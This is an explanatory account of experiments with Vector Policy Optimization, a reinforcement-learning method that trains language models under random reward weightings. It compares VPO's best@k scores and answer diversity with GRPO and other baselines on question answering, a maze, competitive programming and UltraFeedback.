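Each VPO output contains three answers, so VPO gets three times as many scores per prompt as GRPO. To check whether this explains the gain, the team gave GRPO 24 outputs per prompt on MuSiQue instead of 8, which matched the number of scores but tripled the number of outputs the model had to write. GRPO's best@3 rose from 0.741 to 0.763, still below VPO's 0.779. With 24 outputs, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, reached 0.765, and GRPO with random weights reached 0.755.

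VPO's margin over GDPO is small. When the team retrained VPO with 100 draws for the experiment on the number of preference vectors, its best@3 was 0.764, about the same as GDPO's. This test also used only three answers, the number at which VPO has the least to gain from variety.

A test of sampling temperature is more convincing because it used 30 answers. On MuSiQue, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increased GRPO's best@30 from 0.767 to 0.788, while VPO's lowest score at any temperature was 0.847. On EUREQA, the gap between the two methods shrank from 0.034 to 0.014, which is less than the standard deviation of VPO's result. Raising the temperature can therefore replace VPO on some tasks, but it left GRPO well below VPO on MuSiQue.

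### A maze where the signals conflict

MuSiQue's separate scores don't conflict, because a response that cites the right paragraphs and answers correctly gets full marks on all of them. The same is true of EUREQA and ToolRL. A perfect model could therefore earn the highest possible R(S) by giving one perfect answer and any two others. In these tasks VPO varies its answers because the model can't reliably get everything right in one answer, and that reason would disappear as the model improved.

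Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues built a maze task that forces a choice between gold and diamonds. On a nine-by-nine grid, gold lies around one corner and diamonds around another. The model has to write out a route to the exit, and the step limit allows a detour to only one of the two corners. A route that reaches the exit scores 1 for doing so, plus the share of gold collected, the share of diamonds collected and the share of lava squares avoided. A route that never reaches the exit scores zero on all four.

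The team trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on 100 new mazes, using the plain average of the four scores for best@k.

| Training | best@3 | best@10 | best@30 | Reward-space diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one route per output | 0.341 | 0.596 | 0.714 | 0.905 |
| GRPO | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.003 |
| GRPO with random weights | 0.414 | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.090 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.420 | 0.435 | 0.436 | 0.187 |
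| VPO | 0.512 | 0.591 | 0.593 | 1.006 |

The GRPO model's 30 routes had practically the same scores, so its first route was about as good as its best. Writing three routes under a fixed reward raised the final score by only 0.004. VPO reached 0.593 and had the highest diversity in the table. Max@k again came close to VPO, with a best@3 of 0.526 and a best@10 of 0.568.

VPO did better than GRPO even though the test used the same equal weights as GRPO's training. The trade-off between gold and diamonds can't directly explain the difference, because a lava-free route averages 0.75 whether it collects all the gold and no diamonds or all the diamonds and no gold, and a model needs only one such route. GRPO's average of 0.432 is below the 0.5 that a direct, lava-free route earns, which suggests that its model seldom learned to make worthwhile detours.

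The team's explanation is that a model trained with GRPO under fixed weights soon stops producing a kind of route that scores badly at first. Under random weights, a clumsy route that picks up some gold is still the best in its list whenever gold has most of the weight, so the model keeps producing it and may get better at it. The team notes that this is hard to measure. If the explanation is right, VPO uses the conflict to explore, and the varied routes are partly a by-product.

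With enough attempts, however, the untrained model beat every trained model in the table. It matched VPO at ten routes and scored 0.714 to VPO's 0.593 at thirty. VPO's score barely improved over the last twenty routes, which again suggests that its lists repeat. Training made the model much better at finding a good route in three attempts but reduced the range of routes it could find in thirty.

### A conditioned policy that ignored its weights

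The team also used the maze to test a preference-conditioned model that gives one route, but the preference weights had no effect on its output. Its best@3 was 0.205 with both equal and random weights. Its best@6 was also 0.205, so further attempts gave nothing new.

This is a striking example of mode collapse, but weak evidence against conditioning in general. The model scored less than half as much as ordinary GRPO, so it had failed at the maze as well as at following the weights. The training set-up may have contributed, because each maze kept the same weighting throughout training. The model never saw the same maze under two weightings, so it could have learned to ignore the weights. MAESTRO and MOC, which also put the weights in the prompt, did respond to them.

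### LiveCodeBench: one attempt or many

A program's pass or fail results on many tests form a natural reward vector. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 24,269 programming problems, one with GRPO and the other with VPO. They tested both on 279 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, all newer than the LiveCodeBench problems used in training.

With a single attempt, the GRPO model solved more problems, but the VPO model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. VPO does worse on a single attempt because R(S) counts only the best answer under each weighting, so the quality of the others does not affect the score. On MuSiQue, too, a single answer from GRPO scored about 0.735 in the temperature test, compared with about 0.66 for VPO. ROSA has a similar drawback for a reader who sees only one response.

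The team then tested both models on 32 problems where neither had passed a single test in 30 attempts. They ran each model inside OpenEvolve, a search program that repeatedly has the model rewrite its candidate programs based on test results. Over 200 rounds, with about 600 candidates per problem, the VPO model kept finding solutions while the GRPO model soon stopped improving.

Search of this kind can use partial successes. If one program handles empty inputs and another handles very large ones, the model may be able to combine them. Under equal weights, a program that passes only an unusual test scores as badly as one that passes only an easy test. Under random weights, it sometimes scores highest. But each method had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference. Like the question-answering tasks, programming involves no lasting conflict, because a correct program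 passes every test.

### UltraFeedback: signals that nearly agree

VPO had its worst result in the experiment closest to ordinary preference training. The team trained Qwen3-4B on requests from UltraFeedback, using five nearly parallel quality scores from the reward model ArmoRM. They then used ArmoRM's overall score to pick the best of k responses to each of 200 prompts.

| Training | best@1 | best@10 | best@50 |
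|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.741 |
| GRPO | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| GDPO | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.776 |
| Conditioned GRPO | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| VPO | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.776 |

A single VPO response scored no higher than one from the untrained model. With 50 responses, VPO matched GDPO but still scored slightly below GRPO and Multi-RLVR. VPO's score rose the most with extra responses, by 0.076 compared with 0.038 for GRPO, but only because it started so low.

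This is probably because the five scores nearly agreed. Their average correlation was 0.95 over the VPO model's responses and 0.82 over GRPO's. If all signals agree exactly, the same response scores highest under every weighting, and R(S) becomes the ordinary best-of-three score under one reward. Training then does not encourage diversity, but it still has the disadvantage that two answers in each list get no reward of their own.

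The correlations don't fully predict when VPO will help. On ToolRL, the average correlation was 0.86 for VPO's responses, yet VPO beat GRPO by 0.027 with 16 answers. The team describes the link between correlation and gain as an observation from five tasks. They measured the correlation after training and over all prompts together. This pooled correlation can be high even when the scores conflict among responses to the same prompt, because responses to easy prompts may score well on all five aspects and responses to hard ones badly.

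Still, this result matters for anyone who wants to apply VPO to chatbots. A developer can train on five aspects of quality under random weights and end up with a model no better than one trained on a single score. Measuring how much the signals disagree on responses to the same prompt would take far less compute than a training run.

### What reward-space diversity counts

The VPO experiments mainly measured variety by reward-space diversity, which misses any difference that the reward signals don't score, such as which view an essay defends. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose this measure because a search program benefits from answers that are good in different ways, but not from answers that differ only in wording. They did not report whether VPO made answers more varied in wording, meaning or point of view.

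The measure also rises when some answers fail. On ToolRL, VPO's diversity was 1.297, compared with 0.044 for GRPO. Failures alone could produce a value that high. If a fifth of the answers scored zero on all four signals and the rest were perfect, the measure would be about 1.3. The high correlation between the scores on this task suggests that many answers were good or bad on all four signals. VPO's lower best@3, 0.897 compared with GRPO's 0.921, fits the same explanation.

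Best@k has the same weakness as pass@k as a measure of variety. *The Illusion of Diversity (2026)*, a study of models trained on mathematics problems, notes that rising success over repeated samples does not by itself show that a model uses different strategies.

When counting distinct answers on MuSiQue, the team separates variety from competence. They count an answer as competent if it earns at least half the maximum score.

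| Average per pool of 30 answers | Untrained model | GRPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Distinct and competent answers | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |

On MuSiQue, the untrained model gave more distinct answers than the VPO-trained model and had higher reward-space diversity. VPO therefore made the model competent on this task while keeping most of the variety that GRPO would have removed. On the maze, the untrained model was nearly as diverse as the VPO-trained one. It was much less diverse on EUREQA and ToolRL, mostly because nearly all its answers failed in the same way.

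### Using VPO for readers who disagree

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues designed VPO to improve search. They assume the developer already knows the final weighting, and they value varied answers because these help a search program find one that scores well under it. Their paper mentions user personas as a possible source of reward vectors, but none of the experiments used personas. The results don't show that VPO covers the views of different groups more fairly.

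One could adapt Vector Policy Optimization by fitting a reward model to each group of readers and showing people the whole list. The running example suggests that this would work well with two groups, since a list of three answers has room for each group's favourite and the compromise. With many groups, making all weightings equally likely becomes a problem, because most of them spread the weight thinly. One group always gets at least half the weight when there are two groups, but this happens in only 31% of draws with five groups and 2% with ten.

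Suppose there are ten groups, each with a favourite response that scores 1 with that group and 0 with the others. A bland response that scores 0.3 with every group would be the best choice under 61% of the weightings. With only two groups, it would never be the best. A developer could make the bland response win less often by lowering the concentration parameter of the Dirichlet distribution, which would put most of the weight on one group at a time. The team kept the parameter at 1 in all their experiments.
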